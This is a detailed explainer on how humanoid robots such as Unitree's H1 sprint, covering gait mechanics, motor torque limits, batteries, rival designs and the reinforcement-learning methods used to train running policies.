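Fast people differ from slow ones mainly in step length. In the experiment by Goto and colleagues, the sprinters' steps at top speed averaged 2.1 metres, about 25% longer than the 1.7 metres of people who did no sport. Calculated from the published averages, the sprinters took 4.3 steps per second and the other group 3.9, a difference of about 10%. Tiangong Ultra's steps were no longer than these sprinters', so its advantage came almost entirely from taking more steps per second.

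MirrorMe's robot, Bolt, showed the same pattern on its treadmill. CCTV+'s *China-Humanoid Robot/Breakthrough* (2026) describes it taking shorter, more frequent steps than its maker, Wang Hongtao. Two robots are a small sample, but experts interviewed by Reuters gave plausible reasons for the pattern. Park Suhan, a roboticist at Kwangwoon University in South Korea, thought that Tiangong Ultra's gait reflected what its motors do best. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, said that short steps could help a robot keep its balance, because it will fall if its stride becomes too wide.

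Robots also have an advantage at the end of the race. Even the best sprinters slow down over the last 20 metres as their nerves and muscles tire. Bolt ran that stretch in 1.66 seconds in Berlin, after running the previous 20 metres in 1.61. Men who finish in 9.91 to 10.00 seconds slow by a similar proportion, from 1.73 to 1.77 seconds. Tiangong Ultra held its highest speed through the final stage, then crashed into a padded wall.

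None of this proves that the H1 runs the same way. Unitree gave no step count, and the two robots have different builds.

### Is it "the physique of an ordinary person"?

Unitree's caption is fair about the robot's weight. The modified H1 weighs 62 kilograms, which is between the averages for male and female medical students in China (68.8 and 57.1 kilograms). The standard H1's height of about 1.80 metres is also ordinary, though a few centimetres above the men's average of 1.77.

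However, the robot that ran had no head or hands. Unitree lists the standard model's height on its product page as 1,520 plus 285 millimetres. If the second number is the head's height, the robot that ran was only about 1.52 metres tall. The missing hands are a smaller difference from the standard model, since Unitree sells hands as an option.

The H1's legs are short for its original height. Clark and Ryan use a standard rule that a person's leg length is 0.53 times their height, which would give someone 1.80 metres tall legs of about 0.95 metres. The H1's legs measure 0.8 metres, counting only the thigh and lower leg, and adding 8 centimetres for the ankle and foot would still leave them shorter than the rule predicts. They match the rule almost exactly when compared with the height of the headless robot. The H1 doesn't have the long legs that helped Bolt in either case.

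The H1 is less like a human runner in how it produces its speed. Each of its legs has five powered joints: three at the hip, one at the knee and one at the ankle. A human ankle also tilts from side to side, and a human foot bends at the toes. Muscles and tendons pull across a person's joints, absorb part of each landing and return some of the energy, while a robot's motor turns the joint directly. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid laboratory at the South Korean university KAIST, told Reuters that a motor "doesn't need to pull and extend like muscles do".

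An ordinary build would not be much of a handicap. Bolt's rivals in the Berlin final averaged 1.77 metres, the same as the male medical students, though they were about 10 kilograms heavier. They differed from the students mostly in muscle power and training. Unitree's caption is accurate if "physique" means weight and rough proportions, but it wrongly suggests that the robot reached a champion's speed with an ordinary person's physical capabilities.

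### When the robot would win

The robot needs room to accelerate. An H1 with a slow start needs at least 34 metres to catch up with the ordinary adult in the example, and more if it reacts late. The person could reach the other end of a car park or corridor first.

The robot also needs a nearly straight course. A runner on a curve of radius *r* has to accelerate sideways at *v*²/*r*. A robot running at 10.1 metres per second on the bend of a standard athletics track, which has a radius of about 36.5 metres, would need 2.8 metres per second squared, more than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A person who swerves around a tree at 5 metres per second, on a curve with a radius of 5 metres, needs 5 metres per second squared. The robot would need about 20 metres per second squared to follow at full speed, twice the acceleration due to gravity, so it would have to slow down. The H1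 drifted even on the straight, and Jamkrajang said that nobody had yet seen a sprinting robot change direction or decide to slow down to avoid an obstacle.

The video shows the H1 only on a running track, so the April run is not evidence that the robot could sprint across grass, gravel, kerbs or stairs, which people deal with every day. The claim that it can outrun most people is therefore reasonable for a race of about 100 metres on a flat, firm, straight track, provided that the robot starts promptly and holds its top speed to the finish.

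## What in the robot's body lets it run this fast?

To run at 10 metres per second on 0.8-metre legs, a robot needs joints strong enough to push down with about two and a half times its weight at every step. The joints must also sweep each leg backwards at a rate of two full turns per second. Electric motors can do both, but a motor produces less torque, or turning force, the faster it spins. Unitree has not disclosed the motors in its sprint version of the H1. The best evidence of the limits comes from Noetix's 1.8-metre humanoid, which had almost no torque to spare at about 7 metres per second.

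### One running step

A runner's speed is step length multiplied by cadence, the number of steps per second. Unitree gave no step count, but at an assumed five steps per second, the robot would need two-metre steps to run at 10 metres per second. The assumed cadence is between Usain Bolt's, about 4.5, and the nearly 6 that Tiangong Ultra may have reached.

A leg 0.8 metres long can't span a two-metre step, so the robot covers more than half of each step in the air. The step begins when a foot lands ahead of the hips. The knee bends slightly as the leg takes the load, the body passes over the foot, and the leg straightens and pushes off from behind the hips. Both feet are then off the ground until the other foot lands. The leg that pushed off has that flight, the other leg's time on the ground and a second flight to swing forward.

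Robots with unusual legs follow much the same pattern. In *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, Crowley, Dao and colleagues (2025) optimised running gaits for Cassie, the Guinness record holder, and found that key properties of the gaits closely matched human running across a wide range of speeds. Cassie averaged only 4 metres per second in its record run, so the similarity may not hold at 10 metres per second.

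### An estimate for the H1

A rough calculation of what the run demanded assumes a 62-kilogram robot with 0.8-metre legs, running at a steady 10 metres per second and taking five steps per second. It also assumes that each leg sweeps from 30 degrees ahead of vertical to 30 degrees behind while its foot is on the ground. This 60-degree sweep is based on human data from Clark and colleagues, who measured an average of about one radian, or 57 degrees, during ground contact.

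The body travels 2 × 0.8 × sin 30° = 0.8 metres while the foot is down, which takes 0.08 seconds. A whole step takes 0.2 seconds. The upward force from the ground, averaged over a whole step, has to equal the robot's weight; otherwise the body would rise or sink from one step to the next. But the foot pushes for only 0.08 seconds, so the mean force during contact is 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 times body weight, or about 1,520 newtons. If the force rises and falls smoothly, it peaks at about 2,400 newtons, almost four times the robot's weight.

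Beck, Taboga and Grabowski (2022), in *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs*, express the same relationship as a formula for running speed:

*v* = (*F*/*W*) × *L*c × *f*,

where *F* is the mean vertical force during contact, *W* is body weight, *L*c is the distance the body travels during contact and *f* is the cadence. For the H1, that gives 2.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 10 metres per second. A runner can therefore go faster only by pushing harder, keeping the foot down over a longer distance or stepping more often.

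The leg also has to turn fast enough for the foot to stay still on the ground while the body moves over it. When the leg is vertical, its turning speed is *v*/*L* = 10/0.8 = 12.5 radians per second, or about two full turns per second.

The assumed cadence matters a good deal, because more frequent steps reduce the force but leave less time to bring the leg forward.

| Steps per second | Step length | Mean force in contact | Time to swing a leg forward |
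|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.2 m | 2.8 × body weight | 0.36 s |
| 5 | 2.0 m | 2.5 × body weight | 0.32 s |
| 6 | 1.7 m | 2.1 × body weight | 0.25 s |

If the ankle and foot add 8 centimetres to the leg, the force at five steps per second falls to 2.3 times body weight and the turning speed falls to 11.4 radians per second.

People have longer legs, so they can run at the same speed with the same force while taking fewer steps per second. At 10 metres per second, the curves that Clark and colleagues fitted to their measurements give a contact time of about 0.10 seconds and a cadence of 4.7 steps per second, which works out to a mean force of 2.1 times body weight. The H1 would need about six steps per second to run with the same force.

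Force is also the main difference between fast and slow human runners. *Pioneers and paradigms in sprint science*, a historical review, credits Weyand and colleagues with showing that faster runners push harder against the ground but swing their legs through the air at a fairly similar rate to slower runners. Later work by Clark and Weyand found that the fastest runners apply more of their force in the first half of ground contact than a simple spring would. A robot whose motors can swing its legs very quickly can instead take more steps and push less hard on each.

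### The cost of landing ahead of the hips

A foot that lands ahead of the hips pushes the body backwards until the body has passed over it. Assuming the force always points along the leg and rises and falls smoothly, the H1 would lose about 0.2 metres per second in the first half of each foot contact and regain it in the second. That fluctuation is twice the difference between the readings of 10.1 and 10 metres per second, so an instrument that measures instantaneous speed could show either value, depending on when in the step it takes the reading.

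Regaining the lost speed also takes a lot of power. At 10 metres per second, a single leg must supply roughly 120 joules in 0.04 seconds to regain 0.2 metres per second, which is about 3 kilowatts. Landing with the foot closer to the hips would reduce the braking, but it would also shorten the foot's contact with the ground and so raise the vertical force.

Springs can supply part of this power. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes BP2, a four-legged robot that engineers from Zhejiang University and MirrorMe built for speed. Each leg has two springs that store energy on landing and reduce the load on the motors. Unitree's specification for the standard H1 lists no leg springs, so the H1's motors probably absorb most of the impact of each landing and supply most of the power for each push-off.

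### Motors and gears

The torque of an electric motor rises with the current through its windings. But a spinning motor also acts as a generator, producing a voltage that opposes the battery's. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current, until at the "no-load speed" the motor can produce no useful torque at all. In the simplest model, torque falls in a straight line:

*τ* = *τ*₀(1 − *ω*/*ω*₀),

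where *τ*₀ is the torque at standstill, *ω* the turning speed and *ω*₀ the no-load speed. Real motor controllers usually cap the current to protect the motor. The available torque then stays level at low speeds and starts to fall only at higher ones.

Gears trade speed for torque. Ignoring friction, a 10-to-1 gearbox turns the joint at a tenth of the motor's speed with ten times its torque, so it adds no power. It also multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by the square of the ratio, in this case a hundred, which makes the joint harder to reverse and harder for the ground to push back on landing. A designer who wants a fast leg therefore can't simply add gearing until the torque is high enough. Tao and colleagues used a computer to choose BP2's gear ratios together with its running motion, then built the robot with low-ratio gearboxes that still let the ground push the joints back.

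Running demands less of a leg motor than the peak torque and speed figures suggest, because a joint often reaches those peaks at different moments. The hip needs the most torque when the thigh reverses direction and the joint is barely turning. The knee carries the most load midway through ground contact, when it changes from bending to straightening. Push-off is harder because the leg has to push and extend quickly at the same time.

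### What the H1's published figures allow

Unitree lists the standard H1's maximum torques as about 360 newton-metres at the knee, 220 at the hip and 59 at the ankle. It gives this version a "potential mobility" of more than 5 metres per second. It has not published torques for the sprint version or joint speeds for either version.

The standard knee might be almost strong enough. When bent 40 degrees, the knee sits about 14 centimetres from the line between hip and ankle. A peak force of 2,400 newtons along that line would require about 330 newton-metres of torque, close to the published maximum. A deeper bend would require more. The knee would also have to deliver this torque while moving, and the published maximum probably applies only at low speed.

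The ankle looks too weak for the robot to sprint the way people do. With 59 newton-metres of torque, it can support a force of 2,400 newtons only if the force passes within 2.5 centimetres of the joint. People sprint on the front of the foot, where the force is much further from the ankle. The robot either had stronger ankles or kept the force almost directly beneath them. Stronger motors add weight, though, and every extra kilogram increases the force on all the joints.

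### Why a light lower leg helps

Swinging the leg takes torque as well. Suppose each leg swings like a pendulum, completing 2.5 cycles per second and reaching 12.5 radians per second mid-swing. Its angular acceleration would peak at about 196 radians per second squared. At that peak, each kilogram at the ankle, 0.8 metres from the hip, would require about 125 newton-metres, more than half the standard H1's hip torque. A kilogram in the upper thigh, 0.2 metres from the hip, would require only about 8. The torque rises with the square of the distance from the hip, because weight farther out has to accelerate more and also acts on a longer lever.

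In this model, swinging a straight 5-kilogram leg with its mass spread evenly would take about 210 newton-metres of torque, nearly all of the standard hip's 220. Folding the knee during the swing lowers the torque needed, in both robots and people, by bringing the foot closer to the hip. Mounting the heavy knee motor high on the thigh also lowers it.

A light lower leg also reduces the force of landing. In measurements by Clark and colleagues, the ankle of a person running at 10 metres per second is moving down at about 2.7 metres per second when the foot touches the ground. If a robot's ankle does the same and stops in 0.02 seconds, each kilogram that stops with it adds an average of 135 newtons to the impact force.

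Tao and colleagues dispute the rule that legs should always be as light as possible. In their computer model of BP2 running at 10 metres per second, reversing a thigh's swing takes about 250 newton-metres, two and a half times what the motor can produce. The motion of the trunk and the other limbs supplies much of the rest. They compare this to two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which Christiaan Huygens noticed in 1665 would fall into step. Each pendulum passes energy to the other by moving the beam slightly, and legs with some mass can do the same through the trunk.

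BP2's performance is some evidence for the argument. It ran at 10.74 metres per second outdoors with peak power of about 1.6 to 1.8 kilowatts in its hind-leg motors, while Hound, an earlier four-legged robot with similar peak motor power, reached 6.5 metres per second. But BP2 also has springs, cleated feet and specially chosen gears, so we can't tell from its speed how much the exchange between limbs contributed. It is also unclear how much of the effect carries over to a humanoid, where each leg has only one other leg and a pair of arms for the exchange. The H1 sprinter had no hands, which made its arms lighter and quicker to swing but less able to counterbalance its legs.

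### Where Noetix's robot runs out

Huang and colleagues give the most complete account of what limits a sprinting humanoid's speed. Their robot's leg motors produce up to 330 newton-metres of torque and have a no-load speed of 19.15 radians per second at the joint. At the highest speed they tested on the real robot, the joints that swing the thigh and bend the knee used about 99% of their permitted torque, and the ankle used about 90%. The robot ran faster in simulation when the engineers relaxed these limits, so torque was limiting its speed.

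Joint speed seems to have been less of a problem. If the robot's legs are about as long as the H1's, its average of 7.14 metres per second corresponds to a leg speed of about 9 radians per second, less than half the no-load speed. Running at 10 metres per second would require about 12.5 radians per second, or two-thirds of the no-load speed. In the straight-line model, a motor with a standstill torque of 330 newton-metres would then have only about 115 newton-metres available. The real figure may be higher if the controller caps torque at 330, but the margin would still shrink as the robot sped up.

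Changing the gears alone would not solve the problem. Raising the gear ratio by a fifth would increase the peak torque to about 396 newton-metres but cut the no-load speed to 16 radians per second, so the robot would have more force at 7 metres per second but be less able to run faster than that. Reducing the weight has no such drawback, which probably explains why Noetix used a version 10 kilograms lighter for the timed run.

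Running this close to the limit makes the robot easier to knock over, because a joint that already uses 99% of its torque to run has almost none left to correct a stumble. In simulation, Huang and colleagues pushed the robot hard enough to change its speed by 1 metre per second. When it was running at 5.5 metres per second, it recovered from every push. At 6.5, it recovered from 72% of sideways pushes and 56% of backward ones.

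The H1's peak speed was about 40% higher than Noetix's average speed. Some of that gap comes from comparing a peak with an average. The rest suggests that Unitree's sprint version had stronger or faster joints than Noetix's, or that its gait used them better, but there isn't enough published information to tell which.

### Heat and battery power

A motor can exceed its normal torque for a few seconds, but it heats up quickly. The heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. As the motor gets hotter, the windings' resistance rises and the magnets weaken, which reduces the available torque while the robot still needs nearly all of it to run.

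In a treadmill test by Tao and colleagues, BP2 ran faster than 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, and its most heavily loaded hip joint heated up by about 1.8 degrees Celsius per second, or roughly 155 degrees over the run. The robot could no longer keep its balance once it had used up its spare torque. At the same rate, a 12-second sprint would add only about 22 degrees, so heat is unlikely to stop a single 100-metre run, but a robot that runs several in a row without time to cool would start each one hotter than the last.

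The H1's battery stores 0.864 kilowatt-hours, more than enough for a sprint. If the robot drew an average of 5 kilowatts, which is a high guess, 12 seconds of running would use about 2% of the charge, and a full battery would last about ten minutes.

Delivering the power is harder than storing the energy. Dividing the battery's energy by its capacity of 15 ampere-hours gives an average voltage of 57.6, so 5 kilowatts would require a current of about 87 amperes. Such a heavy current lowers the battery's voltage. A motor's no-load speed rises with voltage, so a fully charged H1, at 67.2 volts, could spin its joints about 17% faster than at the average voltage, which would help in a record attempt.

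Repeated runs also wear out the machine. Guo Yijie, technical lead of Tiangong Ultra, says fast running over long distances will expose problems with structural fatigue, joint cooling and drivetrain durability, according to Marathon Handbook.

### How rival makers built for speed

Honor worked on several of these limits at once when it lengthened Lightning's legs from 0.95 to 1.05 metres. Gao Shiming, who leads the company's work on robot perception, said it also changed the proportions of thigh and lower leg, made the structure lighter, and gave the joints more torque and a quicker response, according to IT之家's *荣耀机器人闪电百米跑出9秒32，打破人类记录* (2026).

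The estimate used for the H1 shows why longer legs help. At 10 metres per second and five steps per second, the extra 10 centimetres would reduce the leg's turning speed from 10.5 to 9.5 radians per second and the mean force from 2.1 to 1.9 times body weight. However, lengthening a leg by about a tenth without changing its mass makes it 22% harder to swing. Honor's lighter structure and stronger joints would help offset this.

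Lightning also has liquid cooling, which Honor developed with the manufacturer Lens Technology, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026). Cooling matters more for a half-marathon than for a sprint, and Lightning had already won a half-marathon in April. 快科技's *荣耀晒闪电机器人最新战报* (2026) gives the peak joint torque as 400 newton-metres, more than Noetix's joints or the standard H1's knee. It also lists the old leg length, so the torque figure may date from before the upgrade too.

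For the 100 metres, Honor added a camera at the hip, the part of the robot's body that sways least, to help the robot stay in its lane.

X-Humanoid, the maker of Tiangong Ultra, concentrated on the upper body. It redesigned parts of the torso and waist to save weight and make the body easier to move while running, its developer told Reuters. A lighter torso reduces the force on every joint in the supporting leg, though the company did not say how much weight it saved. Guo said the company had also improved the motors, the range of movement and the control software.

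### Comparing robots with different bodies

These changes make a humanoid's speed a poor measure of its software's quality. Noetix's results show how much the body matters. Huang and colleagues used the same training method on their 1.8-metre robot and on one 1.36 metres tall, and the larger one ran 57% faster, though size alone doesn't explain the gap.

Engineers often adjust for size using the Froude number, *v*²/(*gL*), where *v* is speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is leg length. Two runners with the same Froude number are equally fast for their size. If Noetix's robots have similar proportions, equal Froude numbers would make the larger one only about 15% faster. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller robot's lower speed to its smaller motors.

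The H1's run looks better by this measure than by raw speed. Running at 10.1 metres per second on 0.8-metre legs gives it a Froude number of about 13. To match that, Lightning would have to run at 11.0 metres per second on its old legs or 11.6 on its new ones. But the Froude number does not account for motor torque, weight or cooling, so a maker can raise it by fitting stronger motors, without improving the robot's control.

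A raw speed record is still a fair way to judge which machine ran fastest, but it is weaker evidence of progress from one year to the next, because the H1 that ran in April 2026 had a different body from the one in the 2024 video. To find out how much of the speed gain came from better software, Unitree would have to run the new software on the old robot.

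## How does a humanoid robot learn to sprint?

Unitree does not appear to have published the controller that ran the H1 in April 2026. *GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on turning a walking controller into a running one, cites only a YouTube video for the 10 m/s run and adds that the models behind humanoid running demonstrations are often unavailable. The best guide to how the H1 learned to sprint is therefore published work on comparable robots, above all the Noetix humanoid that averaged 7.14 m/s over 100 metres, though Unitree's method may differ.

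The published methods share a basic approach. Engineers train a neural network, called the policy, to control a simulated copy of the robot by trial and error. In this process, known as reinforcement learning, the simulator scores the robot's behaviour, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The engineers then load the trained policy onto the real robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. They choose what to score but don't program the stride itself, which develops during training as a movement that scores well for that robot's body.

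### Inside the training loop

Anyone with a suitable computer can try this kind of training on a simulated version of the ordinary H1. *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, uses public software to train the simulated robot to follow a speed command. It does not aim at sprinting, but the training loop is much the same.

Huang and colleagues, the engineers from Noetix and Tsinghua University behind that robot, describe their training loop in the most detail. They ran 32,768 simulated robots at once, 4,096 on each of eight graphics cards. Each robot received a command for its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and had up to 20 seconds to follow it.

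Fifty times a second, the policy takes in 63 numbers: the command, the torso's tilt and rate of rotation, the angle and speed of each of the 17 joints, and the policy's own previous output. It works from the latest ten sets of readings, which cover a fifth of a second, and calculates a target angle for every joint. A much simpler controller then turns each target into a torque. Lin and colleagues write the rule as

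*τ* = *K*p(*q*\* − *q*) − *K*d *q̇*,

where *q*\* is the target angle, *q* the actual angle, *q̇* the speed at which the joint is turning, and *K*p and *K*d are fixed stiffness and damping. The joint behaves like a damped spring pulling towards the target. A target well beyond the leg's present position therefore produces a hard push, even if the leg never gets there.

Fifty sets of targets a second is not many for a sprinting robot, which moves 20 centimetres between sets at 10 metres per second. If each foot spends 0.08 seconds on the ground, as in the earlier estimate for the H1, the policy can adjust the leg only about four times before the foot lifts off.

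The 63 numbers do not include the robot's forward speed. None of the robot's sensors measures it directly, so the policy has to infer it from how the legs and torso are moving. The simulator has the true speed, and Huang and colleagues feed it to a second network, the critic, which predicts the total score a robot will collect from that point on. Training then makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. The real robot runs the policy without the critic.

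In *SPRINT*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Unitree's smaller humanoid, the G1, to run at up to 6 metres per second. When they withheld the extra information from the critic, the robot's top average speed in simulation fell from 5.96 to 5.46 metres per second.

The missing speed reading may also help explain why Noetix's robot finished its 100-metre run slightly sooner than its commanded speed of 7.0 metres per second should have allowed. A policy that can only estimate its speed may settle slightly above the commanded speed, and nothing on board will correct it.

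A full training run for the Noetix robot takes about 15 hours and consists of 10,000 rounds of trial and adjustment. Wei and colleagues needed about six and a half hours on a single graphics card. Other makers are evidently not kept from copying the April run by a lack of computing power.

### How the score works

The most important part of the score compares the robot's speed with the command. A typical version is

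*r* = *w* exp(−(*v*\* − *v*)²/*σ*²),

where *v*\* is the commanded speed, *v* the actual speed, *w* the maximum score and *σ* the tolerance. Huang and colleagues set *w* to 5 and *σ* to 0.5 metres per second.

If the command is 7.0 metres per second and the robot runs at 6.5, the error is 0.5. The exponent is then −0.25/0.25 = −1, and the robot scores 5 × 0.368 = 1.84 at that moment. It would score 4.80 at 6.9 metres per second and 0.09 at 6.0.

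The score is below one millionth at 5 metres per second and even smaller at 4, so a robot that is still learning gains practically nothing by speeding up from 4 to 5. Engineers avoid this with a curriculum, which starts with slow commands and raises them as the robot improves. The idea predates humanoid sprinting. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues used an adaptive curriculum to get the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot from MIT, to 3.9 metres per second. When Wei and colleagues removed the curriculum, the G1's top speed in simulation dropped from 5.96 to 4.48 metres per second. Huang and colleagues also add a separate bonus for forward speed.

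A robot rewarded only for speed in a simulator may learn to run in a way that would wreck a real one. Huang and colleagues use 21 scoring terms, not counting the score for style. They subtract points when a foot slides or lands too hard, when the feet come within 20 centimetres of each other, when anything other than a foot touches the ground, and when a joint nears its angle, speed or torque limit. An energy penalty keeps the power at each joint within what the motors can deliver.

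Some terms in the robot's score define what counts as running. Wei and colleagues penalise the robot for having both feet in the air below 1.5 metres per second, and for having both on the ground above 3. They also let the torso lean further forward as the commanded speed rises, up to about 24 degrees at 6 metres per second. So when a paper describes a robot "discovering" how to run, the engineers may have already specified part of the gait in the score.

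### From the simulator to the real robot

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly. The motors respond late, the battery pack weighs slightly more than designed, and a track may be damp. Engineers therefore vary the simulated robots, so that a policy tuned to one exact set of conditions scores badly overall.

Huang and colleagues vary the robot's mass by up to 5 kilograms either way and shift its centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres. They also change the friction and the joint controllers' strength. They delay the motors' response by up to 20 milliseconds, a quarter of the time the H1 is estimated to spend on the ground in each step. Every 5 to 10 seconds, a simulated shove changes the robot's velocity by up to 1 metre per second. Lin and colleagues, whose robots only jog, limit this change to 0.22 metres per second.

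The policy then goes onto the robot without further training. The results can be surprisingly close to the simulation. Wei and colleagues commanded the real G1 to run at six speeds from 1 to 6 metres per second, and its average speed was always within 0.06 metres per second of the simulated robot's. At the highest commanded speed, the simulated robot averaged 5.96 metres per second and the real one 5.91. The "peak" of 6 metres per second in the paper's summary is the commanded speed, which the real robot did not quite reach.

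This is good evidence that simulation can prepare a humanoid to run at 6 metres per second. It is weaker evidence for 10 metres per second, because motors near their torque limits have little torque left to correct for the simulator's errors.

### Why the feedback gets worse above 4 metres per second

Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary policy starts to falter at about 4 metres per second. Each landing jolts the robot, and the torso has to twist back and forth to counterbalance the legs. As the speed rises, this shaking dominates the sensor readings, so a single reading no longer shows whether the robot is starting to fall or just wobbling as it normally does during a stride.

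The readings become useful again when the policy relates them to their place in the stride. A leftward twist of the torso may be normal just after the right foot lands but the start of a fall a tenth of a second later. The simplest network receives the last ten sets of readings as one long list and has to learn which numbers came earlier.

The Noetix policy has a history encoder that converts each set of readings into a short code and marks the code with its place in time. The encoder then uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, to set how much weight each moment gets. It condenses the result into 128 numbers, which the rest of the policy combines with the command and the latest readings. The policy's advantage over the plain network it replaced does not come from size, because it has slightly fewer adjustable parameters, about 472,000 in total.

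In simulation, the engineers commanded both versions to run at 6.5 metres per second. The plain network levelled off near 6.0, only about 8% short, while the one with the encoder reached 6.5. Three other designs that process readings in time order without this kind of encoder, including two older types of recurrent network, also reached 6.5. Changing the length of the history from 5 to 20 readings made almost no difference. Attention itself therefore seems unnecessary for straight-line speed.

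Attention mattered much more in a turn. When commanded to turn at 6.5 metres per second, the robot ran circles 1.8 and 2.2 times as wide with the two recurrent networks as with the attention-based policy, and it fell over with the other design.

### Teaching a sprinter to turn

Most walking robots learn to turn by matching their turning rate, measured by a gyroscope in the torso, to a commanded rate. This method fails at a sprint because the torso twists back and forth much faster than the robot turns. If the command is to turn at 0.35 radians per second (about 20 degrees per second) while the torso twists at up to 2 radians per second, the gyroscope mainly measures the twist at most moments. The robot can then improve its score by suppressing a movement it needs for balance, or it can stop following the turn command.

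Huang and colleagues instead score the direction in which the whole body is travelling. This changes slowly, because the sideways pushes from the left and right feet largely cancel over a full stride. Their heading-direction reward is

*r* = exp(−*e*/*σ*²) − *βe*, with *e* = 1 − cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the target direction, *σ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.1. A robot heading exactly the right way scores 1. One that is 45 degrees off scores about 0.52, and one that is 90 degrees off scores 0.03. The small second term keeps the score falling even when the robot is facing almost the wrong way, where the exponential has nearly flattened out. That helps most at the start of training. Below 2 metres per second, where the torso shakes less, the engineers go back to scoring the turning rate.

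They compared the two rewards in simulation by commanding robots to run 15 laps of a circle at 6.5 metres per second. A robot that followed the command perfectly would run a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres.

| | Heading-direction reward | Turning-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning radius | 24.2 m | 146.7 m |
| Drift of the circle's centre per lap | 1.7 m | 8.2 m |
| Posture | Leans more than 13° into the turn | Nearly upright |

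At this command, the robot trained with the new reward turns tightly enough to follow the bend of an athletics track, which has a radius of about 36.5 metres, while the other would run off the outside. The robot learned to lean because it would fall outwards if it stayed upright in a tight turn, even though leaning was not part of the score.

Both radii come from simulation, but the real robot also leaned by more than 25 degrees while turning at a commanded 5.5 metres per second. A steady 25-degree lean at that speed would imply a turning radius of roughly 6.6 metres. The engineers did not report a measured radius, and 25 degrees was the maximum lean, so the real turn was probably wider. The turn still partly supersedes Parunchaya Jamkrajang's comment in August 2026 that nobody had yet seen a sprinting robot change direction, although the Noetix robot turned on command and not because it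 had detected an obstacle.

### Scoring the style of a run

A robot can move in many different ways at the same speed and in the same direction. To make the movement look natural, Huang and colleagues adapt recordings of people to the robot's proportions. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these recordings from the robot's movements. The robot earns points when its movements resemble the recordings so closely that the discriminator can't tell them apart. These points make up a fifth of the blended score, so style influences the run without overriding the speed command.

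The recordings cover standing, turning on the spot, walking and running. With one discriminator for all four, the robot could earn style points for any of them, whatever the command was. When told to turn on the spot at 0.6 radians per second, it turned at only 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time, because standing still also earned style points. The engineers then gave each skill its own discriminator, and the robot turned at 0.59 radians per second.

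Using separate discriminators is less important for sprinting. Both versions could run, although separate discriminators brought the running motion about 18% closer to the human recordings. Their main benefit is that one policy can stand, turn, walk and sprint, whereas Cassie needed a separate network for standing.

### How well the Noetix robot copes with a shove

The timed 100 metres shows that the method works outside the simulator. In simulated push tests at 6.5 metres per second, however, the robot recovered from only 56% of backward pushes.

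Huang and colleagues attribute this to the motors' torque limits, but the policies' training may also be a reason. The policies in their speed tests were trained on commands of up to 5.5 metres per second, so 6.5 was outside their training range. If the push tests used the same policy, it had to recover from a hard shove at a speed it hadn't been trained on. In that case, training at higher speeds might improve the result without changing the motors.

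The robot did better against sideways pushes, recovering from 72% of them. But each figure comes from only 50 trials, so the gap of 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Running faster than the recordings

Style scores need recordings, and recordings of fast running are scarce. Wei and colleagues took theirs from LAFAN1, a public collection of human movement. They used five clips totalling 14 seconds, and the fastest shows a person running at only 3.40 metres per second. The limited space in indoor motion-capture studios is probably part of the reason, since a sprinter needs tens of metres to reach full speed and more to stop.

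The researchers extended the recordings by treating running as a repeating motion. Adding up a few smooth waves can approximate each joint's movement over a stride. A network learned how these waves change from the slowest clip, at 0.68 strides per second, to the fastest, at 1.58. The researchers then used the network to generate a movement at 2.3 strides per second, to match a speed of 6 metres per second. The policy learned to correct this movement to keep the robot upright.

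A stride is two steps, so the fastest recording has steps of about 1.08 metres. At 6 metres per second and 2.3 strides per second, each step must be about 1.30 metres. Most of the extra speed therefore comes from quicker steps rather than longer ones. At 2.3 strides per second, the joints swing through nearly the same angles as in the fastest recording, which the researchers count as a success. That keeps the movement within the robot's physical limits, but it makes the guide closer to a speeded-up run than to a human sprint, because people generally swing their thighs wider and bend their knees more as they approach top speed.

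Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology needed even less human data for *Chasing Autonomy*. They started with a single running step from the same collection. Copying a person's joint angles onto a robot often gives an impossible movement, because the robot's limbs and weight distribution are different. They therefore had a computer search for the movement closest to the human one that the robot could physically perform. The foot must not slip, the joints must stay within their limits, and the end of the step must mirror its beginning so that the robot can repeat it indefinitely. By changing the required step length, they produced a library of running movements at speeds from 1.2 to 3.6 metres per second.

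The library made the robot follow its speed commands better. In simulation at 3.2 metres per second, the best policy trained on it missed the commanded speed by about 0.08 metres per second, against about 0.25 for policies that used the same reward but copied the human movement directly. The real G1 reached 3.3 metres per second on a treadmill and ran more than 250 metres without a break outdoors. However, the library stops at 3.6 metres per second, so it does not solve the shortage of fast recordings.

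Lin and colleagues start from an existing walking policy rather than recordings of people. They keep the policy unchanged and run its internal clock at 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the normal rate. A second network learns how to mix the four movements for each commanded speed, and a third adds corrections. Training also rewards the leg for compressing and rebounding like a spring, as a runner's does. When the researchers instead kept training the walking policy at higher speeds, it became worse at walking and never learned to run properly.

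| Work | Robot | Human movement used | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Noetix, 1.8 m tall | 268 seconds | 7.14 m/s, average over 100 m |
| Wei and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 14 seconds | 5.91 m/s, average on the real robot |
| Olkin and colleagues | Unitree G1 | One running step | 3.3 m/s, on a treadmill |
| Lin and colleagues | Unitree G1 and two Booster models | None | 2.5 m/s, highest command tested |

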